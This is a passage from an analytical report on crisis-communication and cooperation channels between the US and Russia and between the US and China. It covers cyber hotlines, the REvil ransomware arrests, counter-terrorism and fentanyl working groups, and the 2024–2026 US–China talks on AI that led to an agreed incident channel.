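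The message arrived in Moscow and reached technical staff, and an answer came back, so the link worked as a communication channel. But the two governments had set it up to clear up misunderstandings, and the Americans were accusing the Russian state of a deliberate operation. Fox Business' *Russian official offers to unveil correspondence with US* noted that US prosecutors later charged 12 Russian military intelligence officers with the hacking. Military intelligence belongs to the Ministry of Defence, which also runs the Moscow end of the link. The 2001 message had been easier to send and to believe, because the Americans wanted to reassure Russia and Russia had good reason to want reassurance.

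Rice thought the Russians could have done more to disrupt the election but held back, perhaps partly because of American deterrence, though she said she could not be certain. Even if she is right, nobody can separate the effect of the October message from that of the four earlier warnings.

Attempts to revive the talks produced little for several years. In July 2017 Trump and Putin discussed a joint cybersecurity unit, but Trump dropped the idea within days, after members of Congress attacked it. Putin's proposals in September 2020 included a cyber version of the 1972 naval agreement. According to the PIR Center, there is no public evidence that officials ever seriously considered it.

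### The ransomware group

In May 2021 criminals attacked the Colonial Pipeline, causing fuel shortages on the American East Coast. They used ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so the attackers can demand money to unlock them. American officials believed the attackers were in Russia, but said they did not think the Russian government was involved. This made talks easier than in 2016, because Moscow could act against the criminals without admitting to anything itself.

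Joe Biden met Putin in Geneva on 16 June. He urged action against ransomware gangs and gave Putin a list of 16 critical sectors that attackers should leave alone, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why the United States Should Have Invited Russia*. *Putin Announces Cybersecurity, Strategic Stability Talks After Meeting Biden* reports Putin's claim that Russia had answered about 12 American requests about cyber incidents, while the United States had ignored 45 Russian requests in 2020 and another 35 in 2021.

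The presidents set up an expert group under Anne Neuberger, Biden's deputy national security adviser for cyber issues, and Oleg Khramov, deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council. Diplomats and law-enforcement officials also took part. According to *Mutual Warning*, an account by the Russian researcher Shakirov, the group had met online four times by mid-July, and its members kept in touch by e-mail and telephone.

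In the group, the Americans wanted Russia to arrest ransomware criminals, while the Russians wanted broader talks that also covered attacks on military command systems. Khramov suspected that the Americans mainly wanted to tell voters at home, "we made the Russians do it".

Sharing evidence was also difficult. The two countries have no extradition treaty, so Russia had to prosecute suspects under its own law, and it needed evidence from American investigators to do so. US intelligence agencies debated what they could release, presumably because the details could show how the agencies had obtained them. Russian investigators complained that they did not get everything they needed.

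In the White House's *Background Press Call on the Virtual Counter-Ransomware Initiative Meeting* (2021), held in October, a senior official said Washington had given Russia information about specific criminals in Russia and had seen "initial steps" in return. The official would not describe these steps. The PIR Center adds that by September the two governments had revived a 1999 treaty on legal assistance in criminal cases, which they had hardly used for years. Russian investigators then began to receive American case material on three hacking groups, Evil Corp, TrickBot and REvil. The link between the two countries' computer emergency teams was also working again.

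### The REvil arrests and the end of the group

On 14 January 2022 the FSB and Russia's Investigative Committee arrested 14 alleged members of REvil. The gang had attacked the meat company JBS, which paid an $11 million ransom, and the software firm Kaseya, through which the attack spread to more than 1,000 businesses. The FSB said it had acted at the request of the American authorities. An official in the White House's *Background Press Call by a Senior Administration Official on Cybersecurity* (2022) said one of the arrested men was responsible for the Colonial Pipeline attack.

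Russia invaded Ukraine six weeks later, and the expert group's work ended. Khramov said in April that the White House had withdrawn from the talks and closed the channel, according to TASS's *US unilaterally shuts down communication channel with Russia on cybersecurity*. He said the two sides had exchanged lists of their critical infrastructure and that Russia had proposed joint measures to protect it. He later dated the American withdrawal to March 2022.

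The Russian courts took much longer. In October 2024 a military court in St Petersburg sentenced four of the men to between four and a half and six years in prison (The Record, *Four REvil members sentenced to more than four years in prison*). It convicted all four of illegal circulation of means of payment, and two also of malware offences (Dissent, 2024, *Four members of REvil sentenced by Russian court*). Four others later pleaded guilty and received five-year sentences, but were released because the court counted their time in pre-trial detention. The court also confiscated their luxury cars and cash, CyberScoop reported. These verdicts cover eight of the 14 people arrested, and what happened to the other six is less clear.

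### Police work or leverage

The White House official had an interest in crediting the arrests to Biden's diplomacy. The FSB's statement is better evidence of cooperation, since a Russian security service gains little at home by saying it acted on an American request. The prosecutions also continued after the Americans had left the group. By autumn 2022 Russian courts had extended the men's detention three times, although some people in the United States had expected Russia to drop the cases. If Moscow had held the men only to bargain with Washington, it would have had little reason to keep them once the bargaining was over.

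The timing of the arrests looks suspicious, however, because Russian troops were massing near Ukraine and hackers attacked Ukrainian websites the same day. Nextgov's *Biden Official Credits Diplomacy With Russia for Arrest of Colonial Pipeline Hacker* (2022) reports that some observers thought Russia could have acted months earlier and that the arrests conveniently drew attention away from Ukraine. The White House official said the two matters were unrelated "in our mind", but declined to comment on the Kremlin's motives.

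The delay is weaker evidence than these observers suggest, because four months is a reasonable time to prepare 14 arrests if the case material began to arrive around September. But the Russian government chose the day, and it could have wanted both to punish the gang and to please Washington. Most likely, American information made the operation possible, and the Kremlin timed it to improve relations, or at least to look cooperative.

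Either way, the episode shows that Russia could find and jail ransomware criminals when its leaders wanted to, but it is weaker evidence that a channel can keep them willing. The US–Russian group produced one known large operation in about nine months, and by summer 2022 security experts had noticed REvil attacking again on a smaller scale. Shakirov writes that after the invasion each government ignored crimes by private hackers who attacked the other side. In May 2022 the Russian foreign ministry described Killnet, a group that had attacked the United States and other NATO countries, as a "community of Russian programmers".

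### The links since 2022

The ransomware group is still closed. In December 2025 Khramov said that cooperation could resume under the 1999 treaty if Washington wanted it, according to Interfax's *Russia-U.S. cybersecurity cooperation could resume with relevant resolve from Washington* (2025). The PIR Center writes that the United States suspended all cyber cooperation after the invasion, so the exchange between computer emergency teams appears to have stopped too. The status of the telephone line between senior officials is unclear.

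The link between the nuclear centres lasted longest. It was still open in October 2023, when Gottemoeller and Zhukov wrote that staff were testing it every two hours, although most other contact between the governments had stopped. Both militaries had reasons besides hacking to keep it, because it carried their arms-control notifications. It is less certain whether the link remains open three years later. Even an open line would not guarantee a useful answer about an intrusion. In October 2016 the Americans sent their suspicions through official channels with specific evidence, and Moscow denied everything. In May 2024 the Russian ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Antonov, was still telling them to do the same, according to TASS's *US rejecting dialogue on cyber sphere with Russia undermines information security*.

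## Counter-terrorism and drug-control coordination since 2001

Terrorists and drug traffickers can threaten two rival governments without working for either. Officials can therefore ask the other side for help without accusing it of anything, as with ransomware in 2021. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the United States and China began regular talks on terrorism, but they disagreed about who was a terrorist. American and Russian agencies have warned each other about particular people and plots, with mixed results. In 2024, the United States and China started a working group on drugs. Their police have since made arrests using shared information, while their leaders have linked drugs to tariffs in their bargaining.

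### The talks after September 2001

The EP-3 collision had damaged US-China relations in April 2001, and the September attacks gave both governments a reason to repair them. China's leader, Jiang Zemin, promised help in a call with George W. Bush on 12 September. Chinese counter-terrorism experts met American officials in Washington on 25 September, according to *U.S.-China Counterterrorism Cooperation* (Kan 2010), a report for the US Congress.

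Francis Taylor, the State Department's coordinator for counter-terrorism, made the return visit in December. He announced in Beijing that the two sides would consult twice a year and set up a working group on terrorist finance. China also promised to consider an FBI office at the US embassy, which Washington had long wanted.

China approved the FBI office in February 2002, and the bureau's attaché arrived that September. An agent posted to an embassy can pass on a name or a request without waiting for the next round of talks. But the FBI did not always learn much from its hosts. In Beijing in June 2007, Thomas Fuentes, who ran the bureau's international operations, asked for "more information" on terrorism. He said the FBI was still assessing whether China's claims about terrorist threats were valid.

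The finance group first met at the US Treasury in May 2002. The one recorded joint financial step from that year was a request to the United Nations to freeze the assets of the East Turkistan Islamic Movement (ETIM), a Uyghur militant group. Afghanistan and Kyrgyzstan joined the request.

Work on shipping containers was more practical. Under the Container Security Initiative, US customs officers in foreign ports check cargo lists and have suspicious containers inspected before they are shipped to the United States. China agreed to join in July 2003, and the American team in Shanghai started work in April 2005. Hong Kong, which has its own customs service, had taken part since 2002, and Kan describes its officers as more cooperative and efficient. In November 2005 the United States and China also agreed to install equipment at Chinese ports to detect radioactive material. China presumably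 had its own reason to help, because a bomb in a container from Shanghai would have stopped much of China's trade.

The US and Chinese militaries carried out no counter-terrorism operations together. China declined the Pentagon's help with security for the 2008 Olympics, but the US Department of Energy sent a team to help look for radiological bombs. Cooperation worked on the civilian side, as it had with nuclear security.

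James Kelly, an assistant secretary of state, said in December 2002 that the United States was sharing terrorism information with China "to an unprecedented extent but making judgments independently". This may not have been much, since the two governments had shared little before. Kan concludes that the cooperation was limited but helped steady US-China relations.

### The East Turkistan listing

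Much of China's interest in the talks concerned Xinjiang, a region in its north-west. The Uyghurs who live there speak a Turkic language and are mostly Muslim, and many call the region East Turkistan. The Chinese government blamed Uyghur separatists for a series of bombings in the 1990s.

On his visit in December 2001, Taylor accepted that some people from western China had been involved in terrorism in Afghanistan. But he said the United States did not regard "East Turkestan" forces as terrorists, and he urged Beijing to deal with the region's social and economic problems by political means. The next month the Chinese government published a report that accused ETIM and other groups of attacks and linked them to Osama bin Laden.

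The United States then partly changed its position. After months of discussion with China, Richard Armitage, who had reassured Moscow over the nuclear link on the day of the attacks, announced in Beijing on 26 August 2002 that the United States had listed ETIM as a terrorist group. The listing froze the group's assets under an executive order.

Both governments now called ETIM a terrorist group, but they meant different things by the word. The American order defined terrorism as a violent or dangerous act that appears intended to coerce civilians or a government. Chinese officials treated separatism, extremism and terrorism as a single threat, which they called the "three evil forces". Peaceful campaigning for Uyghur independence did not meet the American definition, but Chinese officials saw it as part of that threat.

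The difference became obvious in December 2003, when China published its own list of four organisations and 11 people. Washington had listed ETIM, but by 2010 had refused to list any other group connected with East Turkistan. One of the other three on China's list, the World Uyghur Youth Congress, merged into the World Uyghur Congress in 2004. Rebiya Kadeer, a businesswoman who had spent years in a Chinese prison, became president of the merged organisation. Bush received her at the White House in July 2008, and a year later the Chinese foreign ministry linked her to terrorism.

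China's list also contained a basic error that would have misled any American agency relying on it. The first person it named was ETIM's leader, Hasan Mahsum, whom Pakistani soldiers had killed ten weeks earlier. The list omitted his successor, Abdul Haq, whom the US Treasury later listed by name.

Kan gives other reasons to doubt Chinese claims. The Chinese report of 2002 described bombings in Xinjiang between February and April 1998 that injured 11 people, but the region's leaders had said at the time that there were no major violent incidents that year. Officials also used the word "terrorism" selectively. In July 2008, a man killed six officers in an attack on a Shanghai police station, and later that month two bombs on buses in Kunming killed two people. The authorities called neither attack terrorism. When police raided a house in Urumqi in January 2008, they described the Uyghurs inside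 as terrorists but found only axes, knives and books.

Beijing had a case that it faced a terrorist threat. Bombs exploded on three buses in Urumqi in February 1997, and Mahsum had led a camp for Uyghurs in Afghanistan. In August 2008 two men killed 16 paramilitary border guards in Kashgar, which the US National Counterterrorism Center counted among the year's high-fatality terrorist attacks. Chinese officials complained of double standards, since Washington wanted China's help against America's enemies but questioned most of what China said about its own attackers.

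### The human-rights objection

Uyghur and human-rights groups said that the American listing helped China justify repression in Xinjiang. Kelly replied that the United States had listed ETIM "not as a concession to the PRC" and had its own evidence of the group's links to Al Qaeda and violence against civilians. But in February 2009 an American appeals court noted that the government had not presented sufficient evidence that the group was associated with Al Qaeda or the Taliban.

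Kelly's denial is hard to accept completely. When Armitage announced the listing, he also said Washington was grateful for China's support at the UN Security Council. In September 2002, within weeks of the announcement, the United States let Chinese officials interrogate Uyghur prisoners at Guantánamo Bay. The US Justice Department's inspector general later told Congress that American soldiers had prepared the prisoners by waking them every 15 minutes the night before. The prisoners said the Americans had also given the Chinese officials personal files on them and their families.

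The United States held 22 Uyghurs at Guantánamo Bay. By 2004 officials were telling reporters that they had no further intelligence value, but the government would not send them to China, where they might face torture or execution. American diplomats asked more than 100 countries to take them. Albania accepted five in 2006 and refused a Chinese demand to extradite them. By early 2010 Bermuda, Palau and Switzerland had taken another 12.

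The human-rights objection is strongest in this episode, because police can misuse even accurate information. An American official who hands over a name cannot control how the Chinese authorities will treat that person or his relatives.

### The removal of 2020

In October 2020, Mike Pompeo, the US secretary of state, removed ETIM from a list to which the United States had added it in 2004 to keep its members out of the country. *In the Matter of the Designation of the Eastern Turkistan Islamic Movement* (2020), the official notice in the Federal Register, cites an immigration law. The asset freeze of 2002 had a separate legal basis, although many reports said that Pompeo had undone the 2002 decision.

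The State Department said it removed the group because there had been no credible evidence for more than a decade that it existed, according to Dawn's *US removes shadowy group condemned by China from terror list* (2020). If so, Washington could have removed it years earlier. Relations with China were very bad by 2020, and Beijing regularly cited ETIM to justify its crackdown in Xinjiang, as DW's *US removes China-condemned group from terror list* (2020) noted. Washington, which had listed ETIM when it wanted Chinese support, removed it at a time when it wanted to criticise China's treatment of the Uyghurs.

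After the US dropped ETIM from its terror list, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Wang Wenbin said that "terrorism is terrorism" and accused Washington of whitewashing a terrorist organisation, according to *China condemns US for ‘whitewashing’ terrorist organizations* (2020). Sean Roberts, an academic at George Washington University, told Radio Free Asia that the decision surprised him because the 2002 listing had already done most of the damage. He also doubted that a group with that name had ever existed, according to *US Drops ETIM From Terror List, Weakening China’s Pretext For Xinjiang Crackdown* (2020).

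### American and Russian warnings

American and Russian agencies have also exchanged information on terrorists, including at times when their governments agreed on very little.

In March 2011 the FSB told the FBI that Tamerlan Tsarnaev, an ethnic Chechen who lived near Boston, had become a follower of radical Islam and was preparing to join underground groups in Russia. FBI agents interviewed him and his relatives, found no link to terrorism and closed the inquiry that summer. The bureau says it asked the FSB for more information and did not get it. In April 2013 Tsarnaev and his brother set off two bombs near the finish of the Boston Marathon, killing three people.

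The Russians had identified the right man two years before the attack, but they had described him as a danger to Russia. The FBI looked into the tip, but its agents could hardly have watched him for two years on that basis. With more detail, the FBI might have kept its inquiry open. The FSB may have withheld that detail to protect its sources, as American agencies often do.

Cooperation went much better in December 2017, when the CIA told Russia about a group planning attacks in St Petersburg, including one on the Kazan Cathedral. The FSB arrested the suspects, and Vladimir Putin telephoned Donald Trump to thank him. The two governments were quarrelling at the time over Russian interference in the 2016 election. Putin's call is fairly good evidence that the tip was useful, because a Russian president would not normally want to credit the CIA with protecting a Russian city, though he may also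 have wanted to please Trump.

On 7 March 2024 the US embassy in Moscow advised Americans to avoid large gatherings, including concerts, for the next 48 hours, because extremists had imminent plans to attack. American officials also privately warned the Russian authorities. Putin told FSB leaders on 19 March that such Western statements resembled blackmail and were meant to frighten Russians. Three days later gunmen attacked Crocus City Hall, a concert venue just outside Moscow, and killed more than 140 people.

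The two sides disagree about how precise this warning was. American officials later told reporters that they had named the hall as a possible target, while the head of the FSB described the information as general. Russian police may have taken unpublicized precautions. But Putin's remarks gave his subordinates little encouragement to take an American warning seriously, and the 48 hours covered by the public notice had long passed by the time of the attack.

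Three cases are too few to show what makes a warning succeed, and they are not a fair sample, because the public hears about a warning when a leader wants to thank someone or when people have died, and rarely when an arrest goes to plan.

### The duty to warn

American officials said they had passed on the 2024 warning under a standing policy called the duty to warn. The principle is several decades old, but James Clapper, who oversaw the American intelligence agencies as director of national intelligence (ODNI is his office), put it into a formal directive only in July 2015, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Intelligence Agencies Have a “Duty to Warn” Endangered Persons* (2015). Under ODNI's *Duty to Warn*, an agency with credible and specific information about an impending threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap someone must warn the intended victims or the people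 responsible for protecting them. The duty covers foreigners as well as Americans, and threats to a building or a business as well as to a person.

An employee who comes across such information must report it immediately. A senior officer checks that it is credible and specific enough for a useful warning, and a different officer decides whether to waive the duty to warn. That officer can waive it if, for example, the victims already know about the threat, they are themselves terrorists or drug traffickers, or a warning would unduly endanger American sources or operations. The agency can also waive it to protect a friendly foreign service's sources. When officers are unsure whether a threat meets the threshold, and no ground for a waiver applies, they are supposed to warn.

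Staff then prepare a *tearline*, an unclassified text that leaves out how the agency learned of the threat. They can deliver it in person, or anonymously if nothing else would protect the source. When an attack is imminent, they can warn first and inform the other American agencies within five days.

Under these rules, a warning can pass between governments that do not trust each other. U.S. officials do not have to decide whether the Russian government deserves help, because their duty is to the people at the concert. The sender also reveals little, because the tearline version conceals the source.

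A recipient who distrusts the sender has more reason to doubt a warning when he can't see where it came from. He may suspect a trick to make him move his police or cancel public events. He can check a name or address only if the sender has included one. The American directive can't oblige a foreign government to check, and an agency whose leader has publicly dismissed the warning may not try very hard.

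### The drug working group of 2024

American and Chinese drug officers have exchanged names and addresses for years. The two countries set up regular meetings on drug intelligence in 2002 and held the eleventh in February 2026, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. make fresh headway in counternarcotics cooperation* (2026).

China's most effective measure came in 2019, when it put all fentanyl-type substances under control as a class at the request of the first Trump administration. Chemists could no longer stay within the law by slightly altering the molecule. Fentanyl, a powerful opioid, has killed tens of thousands of Americans a year. *Illicit Fentanyl And China’s Role* (Barrios and Senger, 2026) cites an American estimate that China was the source of 97% of the high-purity fentanyl seized from shipments to the United States in 2016 and 2017. Since the 2019 controls, American authorities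 have found almost no fentanyl coming directly from China. But criminal groups, mainly in Mexico, now make the drug themselves from ingredients called precursors, which they buy from Chinese companies and many of which have legitimate uses.

China suspended drug cooperation with the United States, among other talks, in August 2022. In November 2023, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to resume it and to create a working group (Congressional Research Service, 2024). More or less in return, the US Commerce Department removed a Chinese police forensic institute from a trade blacklist.

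The counternarcotics working group first met in Beijing on 30 January 2024. The American delegation came from the departments of homeland security, justice, state and the treasury, according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Counternarcotics Working Group* (2024). Jen Daskal, a deputy homeland security adviser to the president, led the delegation. Wang Xiaohong, the Chinese minister of public security and head of the country's narcotics commission, hosted. The cybercrime dialogue of 2015 had involved much the same agencies. Reuters' *China, US to cooperate on fentanyl, Beijing hopes for ‘positive energy’* (2024) called the launch the first overt sign of cooperation on fentanyl since late 2019.

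*China-US Counternarcotics Working Group inaugurated in Beijing on Tuesday* (Yang, 2024) reports that Wang asked for mutual respect and equality. The State Department's *Launch of United States-People's Republic of China Counternarcotics Working Group* (2024) lists more practical aims for the group: coordinating policy and policing, supporting particular enforcement actions and exchanging information.

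Senior officials met again in Washington that summer, and in September 2024 China put three more fentanyl precursors under control. It added two in July 2025 and controlled seven by the end of that year, according to Global Times' *Chinese authorities solve multiple drug cases based on US-provided intelligence* (2026). It has also controlled nitazenes, another family of synthetic opioids, as a class. Seven fentanyl precursors are also under international control, so a UN convention already required at least some of China's controls. The working group may have made China act sooner.

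### A case file from 2026

Police on both sides have also worked on individual cases. In early May 2026 American officials gave the Chinese police information on two Chinese citizens. The information matched a case the police already had open, and in mid-August they arrested 21 people in Hebei province and elsewhere, Xinhua reported. US authorities had earlier arrested two Americans who had allegedly bought chemicals to make synthetic cannabinoids, which imitate the effects of cannabis. The drugs went to inmates in several American prisons.

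The American partner in this case was the FBI, which had set up a separate drug working group with the Chinese police ministry in January. Yuyuan Tantian's *禁毒合作写入成果共识，中美还可以做更多事* (2026), a Chinese commentary, points out that the police had seized chemicals not yet on any Chinese control list. It also acknowledges that many of the joint cases began with an American request.

Another tip took much longer to produce a result. In August 2026 a Chinese court convicted two men of sending precursors abroad, based on information the US Drug Enforcement Administration had supplied in 2023. Formal drug cooperation was suspended for most of 2023, so the tip may have reached China during the suspension.

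It is much harder to say whether any of this saved lives. Synthetic opioids killed about 37,400 Americans in 2025, 52% fewer than in the worst 12 months on record, according to Barrios and Senger. But those 12 months ended in June 2023, so deaths had begun to fall before Biden and Xi agreed to create the working group. As with Chinese hacking in 2014, the improvement started too early for the talks to have caused it, though they may have contributed to it.

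### Chemicals and tariffs

After returning to office, Trump used China's role in the fentanyl trade to justify a tariff on Chinese goods, which stood at 20% by mid-2025. According to The Express Tribune (2025), China placed controls on two fentanyl precursors that July, just after the US ambassador met Wang, and a person familiar with American thinking hoped this might help get the tariff lifted. The Chinese foreign ministry called the controls an "independent measure", presumably because it did not want to be seen giving in.

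China's next export controls on drug precursors each came shortly before or after a meeting between Trump and Xi. In November 2025, after the two leaders met in South Korea, China began requiring permits to export 13 chemicals to the United States, Canada and Mexico. It added three more in May 2026, after their summit in Beijing, and two in September, a few days before they met again. The Associated Press's *China expands export control on drug precursors ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026) gives the total as 18.

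The US Supreme Court struck down the fentanyl tariff in February 2026, according to the same report. That May, the Spokesman-Review's *China restricts chemical exports to U.S. in fentanyl crackdown* still described a 10% tariff first imposed over fentanyl, so the two reports differ on how much of this pressure was left. China kept adding chemicals either way, so the tariff can't have been its only reason. It may also have wanted something to offer before each summit.

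Liu (2026), in testimony to Congress, said Biden had relied more on working-level diplomacy and Trump more on tariffs. She thought both methods had produced some results but neither had produced lasting enforcement. Tariffs may well have brought the subject to Xi's attention faster than a working group could. But a government that is rewarded for each new control has a reason to hold some back. If Chinese officials already knew in spring that traffickers were buying a certain chemical, waiting for a September summit gave the traffickers several more months to buy it.

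Congress was also adding pressure. On 27 August 2026, about two weeks after the arrests in Hebei, members of the House committee on China reintroduced a bill to sanction Chinese companies in the fentanyl trade, according to News On AIR's *US lawmakers tighten China-linked fentanyl networks by reintroducing bill* (2026). The arrests went ahead despite the tariffs, and the two governments still announced the case in September despite the bill.

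### Which tasks worked

In each of the successful exchanges, the recipient could use the information under its own law. Chinese police arrested the people in Hebei without needing the American definition of a drug offence, and the FSB arrested a group in St Petersburg without having to share the US government's views on terrorism.

Lists of chemicals worked for China and the United States, but lists of terrorists failed, because laboratories in both countries can test a powder and agree on what it is, and no such test exists for a terrorist. The one terrorist listing that the United States granted China was a source of dispute for the next 18 years. Officials discussing terrorist misuse of AI will face the same disagreement over who counts as a terrorist. They could avoid some of it by describing the act they want to prevent, such as making a nerve agent, rather than the kind of person who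 might do it.

Joint policy was the least successful part. By 2010 Washington had refused to list any more of the groups that China called terrorist, and the larger decisions on drugs depended on summits and tariffs. Even the chemical lists need constant work, because traffickers switch to substances that are not on them. Yuyuan Tantian quotes a Chinese researcher who says American chemists are now testing precursors that criminals might use next, and that participants in private and semi-official meetings between the two countries have begun to discuss them.

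## Official US–China talks on AI, 2024 to 2026

American and Chinese officials held their governments' first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, then held no second round for more than two years. In September 2026 the two governments agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents. They gave this work to the officials who negotiate tariffs, and by early December they had published almost nothing about how the channel would operate.

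### The Geneva meeting of May 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to official AI talks at their 2023 summit in California. US and Chinese delegations met on 14 May 2024 to exchange views. The two governments published separate accounts of the meeting but no joint text.

Yang Tao, who ran the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, chaired the Chinese side. The American chairs were Tarun Chhabra, senior director for technology and national security at the National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology. The Chinese delegation included officials from the science and industry ministries, the national planning commission, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign-affairs office. The other Americans came from the National Security Council, the State Department and the Commerce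 Department, according to Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024), which relays the Chinese foreign ministry's account.

The Chinese delegation wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for AI governance. It also objected to American "restrictions and suppression" in AI, presumably meaning mainly the limits on chip sales. The Americans wanted to compare how the two countries manage the risks of AI and raised concerns about its misuse, including by China.

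MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) argue in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* that the meeting was mismatched because the United States sent technical experts while China sent political and foreign-policy officials. They say the conversation drifted into politics and trade as a result.

The participants' jobs only partly support this. Chhabra and Center worked on technology, but in policy posts, and four of the Chinese bodies plan, fund or regulate technology. The chairs' jobs differed more. Yang's department dealt with the whole relationship with the United States, so he handled AI alongside issues such as Taiwan and tariffs, and he could hardly have left the chip limits unmentioned. His complaint also reached the Commerce Department, which administers those limits.

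MacCarthy and Schonander say the meeting focused on military uses of AI. If so, the people who knew most about the subject may have been missing, since the Chinese account lists no defence ministry or military officer from either country.

That account gave no date for a second meeting, and none took place while Biden was in office. MacCarthy and Schonander blame the mismatch, but a government can fix that by sending different people. The disagreement over what the talks were for was probably harder to resolve. The Chinese wanted relief from restrictions that the Americans did not intend to discuss, and they could talk about AI governance at the United Nations anyway. Unlike the two navies' talks, which had a yearly review, the Geneva talks had no regular meeting to prepare for, so they could lapse without anyone cancelling them. The American election that November may also have discouraged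 planning. Neither government is known to have given a reason for not meeting again.

### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024 and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their written accounts of the meeting.

The statement required little change from the United States, because the Pentagon had already promised in its 2022 nuclear review to keep a human "in the loop". MacCarthy and Schonander argue that neither government made its restraint depend on the other's. Each thought the policy wise for its own reasons, and the two sides negotiated only when and where to announce it. The announcement still had some use, because an official in either country who later wanted to automate a launch decision would have to contradict their leader's published statement.

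But the sentence covers only the final decision. A president who has a few minutes to act on a computer's warning and recommendation is still formally in control. The leaders did not say how far AI may be used to detect an attack or advise on a response.

Retired general Jack Shanahan credited years of track two dialogue for the statement. The Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing had brought together American and Chinese specialists on AI and national security since 2019, more than four years before the Geneva talks, so private experts had had longer to work on the subject than officials. But no traceable step links a particular private meeting to the words the leaders used.

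Biden left office two months after the Lima meeting. In May 2026, TAG24 published an AFP report that little further cooperation on AI had followed the statement.

### Mythos and the Beijing summit of May 2026

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced that Mythos, a model it was withholding from the public, had found previously unknown flaws in software. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organisations access so they could repair their systems. The programme later grew to 150 organisations in 15 countries, none of them Chinese. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, turned down a Chinese think tank that asked for access.

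MacCarthy and Schonander call the Mythos announcement the turning point for official talks. Mythos worried the two governments for different reasons. American officials feared that criminals would get hold of such a model. Chinese institutions were not allowed to use Mythos and had to consider that foreigners could use it to find flaws in their software.

Donald Trump met Xi in Beijing in mid-May. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the two countries would set up a "protocol", particularly to keep non-state actors from getting hold of such models. On 19 May, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an "intergovernmental dialogue" on AI. In the remarks TAG24 quoted, he spoke of making AI serve "the common well-being of the international community" and did not mention a protocol.

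The timing fits the claim about Mythos, since the agreement came five weeks after Anthropic's announcement and Bessent described the danger that Mythos had made obvious. But leaders also like to announce something at a summit, and a dialogue without an agenda is easy to agree to. Bessent's protocol would have been more valuable than Guo's dialogue, because a protocol implies steps that someone must follow.

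The two governments then had to decide who would run the talks. In July, MacCarthy and Schonander mentioned a rumour that China might send Cai Qi, a member of the Communist Party's seven-man top leadership. They worried that his presence would make the first meeting somewhat political, and urged the United States, if China did send him, to send someone of equal rank as well as technical experts. China chose He Lifeng, the vice-premier who was already negotiating with Bessent on trade.

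### The first exchange, inside the trade talks

Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met the Chinese team in New York on Sunday 20 September, four days before Trump received Xi at the White House. Bessent called the meeting a "very successful engagement with the Chinese on trade and AI" (Mueller 2026: *US, Chinese officials talk trade, AI ahead of Xi visit*). The officials discussed how to set up a formal AI dialogue. The Americans also proposed an alert system for AI incidents that amount to national security threats (Stan 2026: *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

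The consultations continued in Washington until 23 September. China's commerce ministry said that He and Bessent had agreed to establish the AI dialogue under the trade consultation mechanism and already held its first session. The ministry described the consensus on AI as one outcome of that round of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*.

The officials seem to have created the dialogue and held its first session in the same few days. A person involved on the Chinese side told Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, that time had been very short, so the two countries planned to take up specific problems in November (Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*).

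The Chinese foreign ministry called the 2024 Geneva meeting the first of an intergovernmental dialogue on AI. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes a commerce ministry spokesman who called the September session the first under the trade mechanism. He may have meant only that it was new to this forum, but there is little sign that anyone treated it as a second round of the Geneva talks.

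### The two texts

The White House published its account of the summit late on 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own the next day. The passages on AI are identical except in a few places, as the quotations in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show.

| Point | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
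| State of the dialogue | The countries "established" it | The two sides agreed "on the establishment" of it |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits" | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Place in the trade talks | No mention in the passage on AI | Under the trade mechanism, in the commerce ministry's account |

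Trump dislikes the word "artificial" because he thinks it makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House said he and Xi agreed to use "super intelligence" instead. The Chinese foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*.

This matters little if both governments mean the same technology. But AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than people, which does not yet exist. If American officials wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model, they could argue that it did not involve super intelligence. The two teams could prevent this with a one-line definition.

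The dates are less clear. The commerce ministry promised a session before the end of November, but "by November", read strictly, means no later than the start of the month. According to the Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the White House was probably referring to the leaders' meeting at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. If so, a conversation between the two presidents could count as the next exchange even if no expert attended.

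The two governments also disagree about where the dialogue should lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Two days before the summit, Trump had told the UN General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" any globalist scheme to control AI, according to The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). Guo called the dialogue an "important pathway" for global AI and wanted the United Nations to play the central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. China had made the same request in Geneva. The incident channel doesn't depend on settling this disagreement, because two governments can warn each other of an accident whether or not either wants a UN body to regulate AI.

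### From Bessent's speech to Shenzhen

He Lifeng, Bessent and Greer spoke by video on 6 November. The Chinese account, in China National Radio's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026), covers trade and includes a complaint about recent American restrictions, but does not mention AI. Such accounts are short, so the three may still have discussed AI.

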